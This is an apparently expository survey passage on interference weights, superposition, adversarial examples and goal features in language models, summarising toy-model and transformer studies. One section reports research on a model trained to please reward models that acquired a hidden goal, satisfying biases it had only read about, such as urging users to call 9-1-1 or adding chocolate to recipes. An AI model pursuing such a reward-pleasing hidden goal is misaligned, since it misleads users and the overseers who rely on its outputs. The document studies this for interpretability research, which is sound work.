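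This network stores 128 features in 16 dimensions, with each feature active on 30% of inputs. The features fall into eight blocks, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block are intended, or roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights. The useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size, and Shi and colleagues note that no threshold can separate them. A large weight from a goal feature to a matching output would therefore not show that training had built the connection for that purpose.

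Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that gave this result, and they found none in which it lasted through full training. The experiment shows that the two kinds of weight can be the same size, but not how often this happens in larger networks.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

Of the two definitions that Olah and colleagues consider, the ideal-weight definition compares the network with one whose features need not share dimensions. It splits each observed virtual weight into two parts:

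observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight

In the copying task, the ideal weight is 1 from a feature to itself and 0 from a feature to any other.

To apply the loss-based definition, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

The definitions can disagree about the same weight. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the network has learned 0.7. On the ideal-weight definition, the connection contains −0.3 of interference. On the loss-based definition, the whole connection is real, because removing it would make the network worse.

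Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every virtual weight in a large model. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested signs that a weight is real that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. They also suggest applying the two definitions to a small number of weights in a large model. The weights from one goal feature to a handful of tokens would be about that many.

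*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) provides a partial check on the harder network. It introduces a method for ranking the parts of a model by importance and applies it to a reconstruction of the network with 128 × 128 virtual weights. Keeping the highest-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower test loss than the full network. Taken together, the interference weights therefore increase this network's test loss.

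It is still unclear whether such methods work in general. Shi and colleagues point out that one approach has recovered the true mechanisms of small networks with superposition by splitting their weights into separate mechanisms. But nobody had tested whether this approach separates intended connections from a known amount of interference.

In another experiment, Olah and colleagues divided 200 features into two sets of 100 and gave each input two active features from the same set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were strongly negative. A strong negative weight between the sets is harmless in this network because the ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero, and the suppressed feature is never active on the same input.

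This experiment suggests that a goal may suppress an output if the two never occurred together in training. An accidental match would therefore be more likely if they occurred together rarely enough for training to leave errors uncorrected, but not so rarely that training pushed their directions apart.

Olah and colleagues ask readers to hold all the claims in their note with low confidence. They think interference weights probably matter much less than real weights for alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). However, they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. The claim would be harder to defend if goal features often affected outputs through interference.

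### When correlations make interference useful

The toy models above mostly use features that occur independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that interference plays a different role when the features are words, which do not occur independently. They trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appear in text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample combines 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and marks every word 1 if it appears and 0 if it does not, ignoring order. They used about 1.6 million training samples, and the compressed layer had between 200 and 1,000 dimensions in the main experiments.

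Overlap can help when two words always appear together. Suppose the network has only one dimension and gives both words the same direction, with length 1/√2. When both are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both read exactly 1. Without this interference, both would read only 0.5. If one word later appears alone, both read 0.5.

The same thing can happen with thousands of features. Suppose that the features are so strongly correlated that every input lies within a space of only *m* dimensions, where *m* is the width of the compressed layer. (Mathematicians call such data low-rank.) A network without a ReLU can then choose *W* so that the matrix *P* = *W*ᵀ*W* leaves every input unchanged, once each feature is measured relative to its average. For feature *i*, this means

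*x*ᵢ = *P*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, summed over every other feature *j*.

The sum is the interference, and it must equal (1 − *P*ᵢᵢ)*x*ᵢ, the part of the reading that does not come from the feature itself.

Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains, and the network still needs the ReLU and negative biases to remove it. Prieto and colleagues found both helpful interference and this suppression of harmful interference in the same networks. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its reading is only about 0.2. In real text, related words such as "December" and "Day" bring the reading closer to 1, and interference improved the reading in 81% of the validation samples containing "Christmas". When the related words appear without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias suppress most of the false reading.

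The network relies even more on context to recover words connected with the Beatles. It recovers almost nothing of "Beatles" when the word is alone, but in real text its readings account for more than half of the variation in whether the word is present. Interference from words such as "barometric" helped the network recover "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contained it. Because the network relies on this interference, it fails to recover "mbar" in unusual contexts.

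Two conditions make this use of interference more common, and the first is a narrow layer. A simplified experiment used 12 artificial months, and neighbouring months often occurred together. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the months in a circle, so that neighbours reinforced each other. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. Networks with 12 dimensions gave each month its own dimension, which removed the overlaps.

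The other condition is weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. To recover each word separately and filter out the interference, a network needs directions of length about one, so its squared weights add up to about the number of words it represents, or about 10,000 for 10,000 words. The low-rank solution needs a total of only *m*, or 1,000 in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, so weight decay favours it. In the Wikipedia networks, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the clusters reappeared at 800.

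Even words that the networks recovered badly fell into the right clusters. The networks had learned roughly where these words belonged from the words around them, but didn't have enough room to represent them accurately. The general statistics of the data can therefore make a rarely used feature's direction overlap with those of related features, even if the network has hardly learned to recover that feature by itself.

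Related features can also form patterns for reasons other than occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network's representations of the cities formed a map, although no pair of cities appeared more than once in the data. The network needed the cities' coordinates to do the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when the researchers removed the dimensions that carried the coordinates, but only to 93% when they removed all the others. A goal feature and an output could similarly overlap because both represent a quantity that the network uses.

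### Goals and the outputs that often accompany them

Suppose a goal feature often accompanies a particular output, as the goal of getting a refund would accompany the word "refund". If a narrow layer represents them the way it represents "December" and "Christmas", the goal feature will overlap positively with the direction for "refund". In ordinary complaint letters, this overlap will help the model produce the right word.

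The two definitions of interference then classify connections differently in the networks that record words. The ideal weight from "December" to "Christmas" is zero, since a network with enough room would read each word separately, so the whole connection is interference under the ideal-weight definition. Under the loss-based definition, the connection is real if removing it makes the readings worse. A language model is a harder case because its task is to predict words, and the presence of one word is evidence for others. Even with unlimited room, it might connect the goal to "refund", and the ideal weight would then not be zero.

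A useful overlap can still cause errors. Unlike a random overlap, one that developed because the goal and the target often occur together will consistently push towards the target, even when the target is wrong. For example, a customer who has asked for refunds in the past might now want a replacement, in a letter that otherwise looks the same. Whether or not such a push could count as deviant, it makes goals and outputs match more often than they would by chance.

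Prieto and colleagues' results support only part of this argument. Their networks recover words that are already in the input, and no feature in them represents an outcome that a system is working towards. Each network also uses the same directions for storing and reading features, whereas a language model can learn different directions for each and avoid some of the overlap. They found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, not to predict the next one.

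Their networks also suppressed many false readings with a ReLU and a bias. Without such a filter on its logits, a language model would have to correct a false push towards "refund" by lowering that logit through another path. Prieto and colleagues note that interference aligns less well with the signal when correlations in the test data differ from those in the training data.

### Unusual combinations that decide the output

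Adversarial examples show what can happen when features no longer occur in their usual combinations. They are inputs changed so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly, but a network gets them wrong. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be partly responsible. In a network without superposition, the weights that determine the reading of the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, *ε*, −*ε*, *ε*, …), where *ε* is small. Slight changes to many other features can then add up to a large change in the reading of the first. In their toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. But they hesitated to say how much superposition explains in real networks, because there are other good explanations.

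Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a task where they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to choose the class with the most evidence in total. Harmful changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. The average match was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

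They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. In two dimensions, the network classified 98.7% of altered inputs correctly with one class per dimension, 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. In another test, they kept one class at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as expected if attacks work through overlap.

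The same experiments show that comparing networks trained from different random seeds can miss interference. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged their classes differently, and an attack made for one network succeeded on another only 5% of the time. When the evidence followed a strong common pattern of correlations, the arrangements were almost identical and attacks transferred 98% of the time. A connection that differs between seeds is probably accidental, but one that appears in every network is not necessarily useful, because the data can lead all the networks to the same arrangement and therefore the same interference.

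Stevinson and colleagues then studied networks that classify photographs. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of an attack. For example, a change that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

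The pattern also appeared in the same kind of classifier without an artificial bottleneck. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay is standard in training, so a layer that looks wide enough to avoid interference may leave most of its width unused.

The overlaps predicted the form of an attack much better than they predicted whether it would succeed. As the narrow layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average size of the overlaps fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58% to 89%. Yet at every width, the networks classified only 11.5% to 13.8% of attacked images correctly. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. Removing most of the interference from this layer also hardly protected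 the networks, perhaps because the attacks could still exploit interference in earlier layers or some other weakness. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, since an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and varied the sparsity of the features. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by adding adversarial examples to the training data (adversarial training), which made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition. Features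 overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Nobody can set the amount of superposition in it, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations, reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if many small overlaps were adding up. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability is due to superposition.

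Gorton and Lewis measure superposition in the toy networks by adding up the squares of all the weights and dividing by the number of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that multiplying the weights by a constant changes this kind of measure. Shrinking a network's weights would therefore make it seem to have less superposition, even if it represented just as many features.

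*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) counts represented features directly and finds that adversarially trained networks represent fewer than ordinary networks. The preprint connects this result to a rival explanation of adversarial vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can destroy. In Elimadi's tests on generated data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, whereas ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. The two explanations would then be compatible, because dropping fragile features leaves fewer to fit into the same space.

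However, the design made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so dropping a weak feature added very little to a network's squared error. By a rough calculation from Elimadi's settings, an attack could change the input by about 1, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. Features in real networks may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

The experiments with known features show that interference can decide an output in artificial tasks. For goal features, this matters more than the dispute over how much superposition explains. But an adversary searches for a combination of features whose overlaps all push the output in the same direction. The features that happen to accompany a goal in an ordinary task have not been chosen this way, so their effects will mostly cancel unless correlations in the training data have aligned them.

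## Interference connections measured in trained language models

In a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers must first extract the features and then infer from the model's behaviour which connections between them are useful.

### Early signs

The first evidence came from a comparison of two one-layer transformers, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained in 2023 on the same data from different random seeds. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders. A feature that responds to Arabic script in one model has a close counterpart in the other, and the activations of the two have a correlation of 0.91. Both features strongly raise the logits of the tokens that make up Arabic writing, but their connections to all other tokens have little relation across the two models. The researchers suggested that these other connections were interference and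 would ideally be zero.

Much of the thinking in the note by Olah and colleagues came from these comparisons, and they designed their toy models to reproduce them. They point to a harder case in the same work, a feature for base64, which is a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. The feature's connections to base64 tokens overlap in size with its connections to other tokens. But in the 2023 plots, the researchers sorted tokens by how well they fitted their interpretation of the feature, not by how each connection affected the loss, so some of the overlap may be useful. For example, the token "fr" occurs in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the feature to promote it only modestly.

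Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, mention an earlier observation about a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each one connects were never active together.

In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Anthropic researchers sampled 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and examined their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers called this suggestive, not conclusive, because the sample might not include the rare text that uses such a connection. A strong negative weight can also look unused because it keeps the second feature off.

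An unused connection between two internal features does no harm while the second feature stays below its activation threshold. It could become an interference route if an unusual task brought that feature close to activating. Connections to logits need a different test because logits have no such threshold.

### Listing every connection in a small transformer

Turner and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to study each connection separately. It has about 2.9 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its single layer consists of four attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

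Because the MLP's neurons tend to mix features, the researchers also trained a transcoder, which replaces the MLP and predicts its output from a larger set of features. The transformer does not rescale its residual stream, so the virtual weights along each path are a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying out all the paths gives six families of connections. The size of each family follows from the number of tokens (4,096), positions (1,024), features (4,096) and heads (four).

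| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and position | Logits | 21.0 million |
| MLP features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Current token and position | MLP features | 21.0 million |
| Earlier tokens and positions, through attention | Logits | 83.9 million |
| Earlier tokens and positions, through attention | MLP features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens and positions | Attention scores, which set where each head looks | 104.9 million |

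The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for every trainable parameter. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model computes exactly what the original does.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Each virtual weight can be measured by how much it changes the model's predictions and by whether the change improves them. The size of the change, called the connection's effectiveness, is half the probability-weighted variance of what the connection adds to the logits, averaged over the training text.

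Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions with and without the connection. (The word "Fisher", which Turner and colleagues attach to the measure, refers to the matrix of second-order terms in this estimate.)

For a connection of weight *w* to the logit of a single token with probability *p*, from a source with activation *s*, effectiveness is the following, where E is the average over the training text:

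½ *w*² E[*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)].

A large weight can be ineffective because its source is rarely active or its target is always very unlikely when the source is active. Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens.

The unit is the nat, the same unit as the model's loss. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 1% of its value.

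Helpfulness applies the loss-based definition of interference, averaging over the training text:

helpfulness = E[loss without the connection − loss with it]

A positive value means that the connection helps the model, and a negative value means that it does harm. For a connection that adds δ to one token's logit, removing it changes the loss at a given position by

log(1 − *p* + *p* exp(−δ)),

plus δ if that token is the one that actually comes next. As before, *p* is the token's probability with the connection in place.

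Suppose the connection adds 0.5 to the token's logit, giving the token a probability of 10%. Removing the connection would lower the loss by 0.04 if another token comes next and raise it by 0.46 if the promoted token does. The connection therefore helps on average if the promoted token comes next on more than about 8% of these occasions. Without the connection, the model would give the token a probability of 6.3%, so the connection helps if it brings the prediction closer to how often the token occurs.

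Because helpfulness gives each connection a single average, it would not separate the request from the address in the hypothetical letter of complaint.

Turner and colleagues found that a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so establishing even the sign of its helpfulness takes a lot of data. The formula for logits takes little compute, but connections to internal features and attention scores require much more. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness for selected examples and random samples, and gave each estimate a 95% confidence interval.

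### How the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE

To predict the "E" after "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the model adds up scores from three paths: a direct one from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", which would produce the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. But "E" is the only token that scores fairly well on all three.

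The direct path also contains the large connection from "IN" to "utions". It is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", and any effect it has on the training data is harmful, because "utions" never follows "IN" there. When Turner and colleagues sort the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" comes first and "E" second, and the others near the top are also plausible upper-case continuations.

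As far as the researchers know, this is the first time anyone has identified an interference weight inside a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss. The measurements show that the connection is large and harmful, and the researchers infer that it comes from sharing dimensions. Unfinished training is another possible cause, because the loss was still falling when training stopped, and some harmful connections might have shrunk with more training. Training wider models for longer and checking which harmful connections remain would help distinguish these explanations.

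Size is also a poor predictor of importance for the connections from "IN". Their sizes roughly follow a bell curve, with a median about a third of the maximum, but their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. The effectiveness values have no gap where a researcher could separate connections that matter from those that don't.

However, the size of a connection's weight is sometimes a good guide to whether the connection is helpful. One MLP feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights helpfully promote the East Asian full stop and the pieces the model uses to build Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, as expected.

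Filtering by effectiveness can also leave harmful connections in place. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but other harmful connections remain mixed with helpful ones among the highly effective connections. A goal feature's connection to a matching token could therefore be large or highly effective without improving the model's predictions.

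### Connections that cancel

A connection can also look important until one finds another that opposes it. One of the MLP features activates on line breaks in computer code, mostly inside repeated blocks of declarations. Its largest positive inputs seem to come from position in the text, which makes little sense for a line-break detector. The connection from the line-break token is weak.

Position contributes to this feature's input both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. In a sample of 271 passages, each increase of 1 in one contribution went with a decrease of 0.993 in the other. The remaining input was roughly constant, at most about 30% of the amount needed to activate the feature.

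Attention provides the decisive input by bringing in evidence from nearby code, such as the word "public". This evidence is about as strong on other whitespace tokens as on line breaks, but it activates the feature on line breaks and not on the other tokens, because those have strong negative connections to the feature and line breaks don't. Turner and colleagues found this mechanism by looking at the most effective and most helpful weights, many of which were negative.

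Similarly, a large positive connection from a goal feature to "refund" might have no effect because another path cancels it. Or the trained route might work mainly by suppressing "refund" everywhere except in the request, in which case the connections that carry out the computation would be negative and wouldn't start from the goal. Determining what the goal contributed therefore requires measuring both its direct effect on "refund" and the paths that oppose it.

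### How strong the harmful connections are

To see how effectiveness and helpfulness are related across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from the six families, oversampling the extremes of the effectiveness ranking. They estimated each weight's helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. At the top of the ranking, all the weights were helpful, and in each family the most effective of them had at least ten times the effectiveness of any harmful weight in the sample.

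This fits with how training works, since a connection that makes predictions much worse raises the loss noticeably, and training tends to correct it. There is much less pressure on a connection that hardly affects the output.

In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, about 13% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so raised it. These figures include many weights whose effects are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The helpful effects add up to about 13 times the harmful ones, and the average harmful weight raises the loss by only about four billionths of a nat per token.

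Interference may still do considerable harm in total, even if no single connection is important. A rough extrapolation from the sample to all 331 million weights suggests that it raises the loss by about half a nat per token. By comparison, the trained model's loss is about five nats lower than if it gave every token the same probability. The estimate could be far off, because the effects of removing single weights can't just be added together.

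Turner and colleagues also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model had not seen:

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Typical fall in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.0107 | 1% |
| 85% | 0.0702 | 7% |

Removing the smallest weights first gave worse results at every level. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, hurt performance badly.

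The removed weights include connections that help slightly, hurt slightly or do nothing, so the table does not show that 85% of the connections are interference. If all the removed weights had been harmful, removing them would probably have lowered the loss. The harm from removing the helpful ones gradually accumulates.

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model sparse enough for people to read. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit in their sample would take 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million connections for a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and features may be the wrong units, and that the same model would look sparser if described by broader categories such as languages or parts of speech. Some connections that look separate here may therefore be parts of a single mechanism.

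### What this implies for a goal feature

If training affects goal features as it affects the tokens and features in this model, each goal feature will have many small, accidental connections to tokens. Some of those tokens may happen to match the goal. On text similar to the training data, such a connection would usually be too weak to determine the output, and other paths would often oppose it.

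This conclusion is about averages, which can hide a strong effect that occurs rarely. Suppose a goal feature adds 0.5 to the logit of a matching token, raising its probability from 0.38 to 0.50. The connection's effectiveness is then ½ × 0.5² × 0.25, or about 0.03 nats. If this happens once in every 100 million tokens and the connection has no other effect, its average effectiveness is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That would put it among the least effective 85% of connections in Turner and colleagues' model, even though it could determine the output whenever the goal was active.

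A sample of 537 million tokens would contain only about five such occasions. If the goal never occurred in the sample, the measured effectiveness would be zero. A fairer test of a rare goal would average over text in which the goal is active, and would have to include unusual tasks as well as ordinary ones. The paths that offset an accidental effect on the output were also trained on ordinary text, and may not offset it on other text.

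The model is very different from one that pursues goals. Nobody has identified a feature in it that represents an outcome it is working towards, and a one-layer model trained on so little text is unlikely to have one. It also has no later layers that could correct or amplify the effect of an early connection. The transcoder is another weakness, since several of its features still respond to unrelated things. The example of "IN" and "utions" avoids this problem because it uses tokens and logits, which don't need to be extracted.

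Interference routes are also difficult to remove in practice. In the expanded model, Turner and colleagues can set a single virtual weight to zero without changing the others. This is not possible in the original transformer, because its virtual weights share the same matrices. Changing a goal feature's direction to break one accidental connection would also alter its other connections.

### Evidence from larger models

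No known study has repeated these measurements of individual connections in a larger language model. The nearest work is *Signal in the Noise*, which examines Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, two small models with several layers. It uses sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. Interventions on prompts, tokens, features and neurons shifted the models' next-token predictions, so interference between unrelated features can affect the output of a model with more than one layer.

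Interventions based on patterns shared by the two models also transferred to other models, which is surprising if the overlaps are accidents of a particular training run. Correlations in the training data may lead different models to similar arrangements, as they did in the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues. Some of the pairs may also have a real connection that people do not recognize. Measuring how each connection affects the loss would help settle this, but shifts in the predictions do not give that information.

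Other researchers try to keep interference out of their descriptions of a model. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a method for training replacement features that each depend on only a few earlier ones, and reports moderately encouraging preliminary results. A sparse description is easier to read, but it could leave out an interference route that exists in the original model. Turner and colleagues mention a similar problem with transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Researchers have extracted small, readable circuits from these models, but a later replication found that such circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

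*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses interference to explain why further training on a narrow set of examples can damage a model's other abilities. It supposes that behind the model's actual weights there is a larger, sparse set of virtual weights, in which each feature has its own weights. This is a hypothesis about large models, and the paper does not identify particular connections as harmful.

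Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness and helpfulness may be useful for studying effects on logits in other settings, although the measures require too much computation for other kinds of connection in the largest models. A researcher who had found a goal feature could therefore estimate the helpfulness of its direct connections to a few matching tokens without listing every connection in a large model. In a model with many layers, those connections would account for only part of the feature's influence on the logits, because later layers also read the feature and add their own contributions.

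## Finding goal features in language models and testing which route they act through

### Telling a goal from a topic

Researchers have to find a goal feature before they can measure its connections, and they can't identify one by its meaning alone. A feature for refunds might be active because a text mentions refunds or because the model is working towards one. It would be a goal feature only in the second case.

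In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it both to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But this is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

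Finding information about future words in a model's activations does not show that the model is planning. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but counting this way takes no planning.

### Planned words

The best-known evidence comes from rhyming poems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw the graphs, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million transcoder features.

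In one prompt, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line and helped produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model produced words that led to "habit" instead. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

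The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is not specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen also found that their planning features seemed to represent the planned word in general. A feature can therefore represent a topic in one place and a goal in another. In the "rabbit" couplet, steering towards "green" changed the final word only when it was done at the line break.

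Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler kind of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to output "accountant" must first output "an". All five models produced the correct article in more than 80% of cases that called for "a", but only the largest reached that level for "an". The two smallest always produced "a".

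In the largest model, features for accounting were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had got it wrong, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

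Evidence of planning in rhyme writing is less consistent across models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui applied activation patching, replacing the activations at the line break with those from a prompt with a different rhyme.

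Only Gemma-3-27B then switched to the new rhyme often, in 63% of completions at the best layer (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). For every other model, the upper end of the interval was 21% or lower. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also proposes simpler ways to detect planning and applies them to rhymes and question answering. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the information they use for the rhyme at the last word. A feature that looks like a plan at the line break may therefore not influence what such a model writes.

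### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model with a broader goal than producing a planned word. Marks and colleagues had trained it to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text described a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these biases, and it began to satisfy others that it had only read about.

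Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or the biases, as a topic feature would be. But it was active in all 100 short user-assistant conversations the researchers tried, whatever their topic. When they removed the conversation format from the same texts, it was active in only one.

The feature also affected behaviour. One bias that the model had only read about favours adding a second poem about the task after a poem. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the second poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations told the user to call 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting, both matching biases in the study. Suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

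In a third example, several routes supported the same answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features promoted this answer only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features for herbs and other ordinary cooking, which didn't depend on the bias features, promoted it more strongly. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

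The goal features were decisive here even though most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere, but that does not make this a case of interference. Training had rewarded the model for mentioning chocolate, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it had learned a fixed habit of mentioning it in any recipe, alongside its more general tendency to please reward models.

### What else changes when researchers amplify a feature

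Many of these experiments use steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations or multiply the feature's strength. Ivanov and colleagues note that steering one concept often unintentionally shifts others, and connect this with superposition.

Hanna and Ameisen steered models that were writing couplets by multiplying the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. In the largest models, about 40% of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme, but the steering also changed the words before it. Without steering, a model given these altered words produced the original rhyme only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly every time when it was given its own original words. That high rate is partly a result of selection, because the researchers used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly.

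The steered models were as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones, which suggests that the altered words had not prepared for it. In another test, Hanna and Ameisen steered the models on 100 passages from children's stories, using features that promote a particular word. The models often produced the word, but few of their outputs also stayed coherent and led up to it naturally. The result was sensitive to steering strength.

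Interference could explain such side effects, since amplifying a feature also amplifies its contribution to every readout it overlaps with. But a side effect may also be a learned association. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" into one poem, the line ended in "hare", and the two words are close enough in meaning that a model would probably learn to connect them.

Another possibility is that steering pushes the activations outside their normal range. At seven times a feature's usual strength, later features may respond in ways that training had no chance to correct. Amplification can also exaggerate interference that is real but normally unimportant. For example, multiplying a goal feature by seven would raise its typical push in a wide model from about 0.08, as calculated earlier, to about 0.55, which could change the output even though the ordinary push would not.

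Even when a feature is active at normal strength, its direct push towards a wrong answer may not be interference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" pushed directly towards "9" while also feeding the computation that produced the correct answer, 27. The direct push was unhelpful here, but it would be useful whenever 4 + 5 was the whole problem, so training probably favoured keeping it.

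### A test for the route

Showing that a feature affects the output therefore does not show how it does so. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features in six levels, and the top two are relevant here. The fifth requires an intervention to change behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires the explanation to predict the results of interventions that researchers did not use to build it. A test of a goal feature could meet both standards as follows.

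1. **Find the goal feature.** Look for a feature that is active before the output when the model is working towards an outcome. Check that changing it alters the steps towards the outcome as well as the final word.
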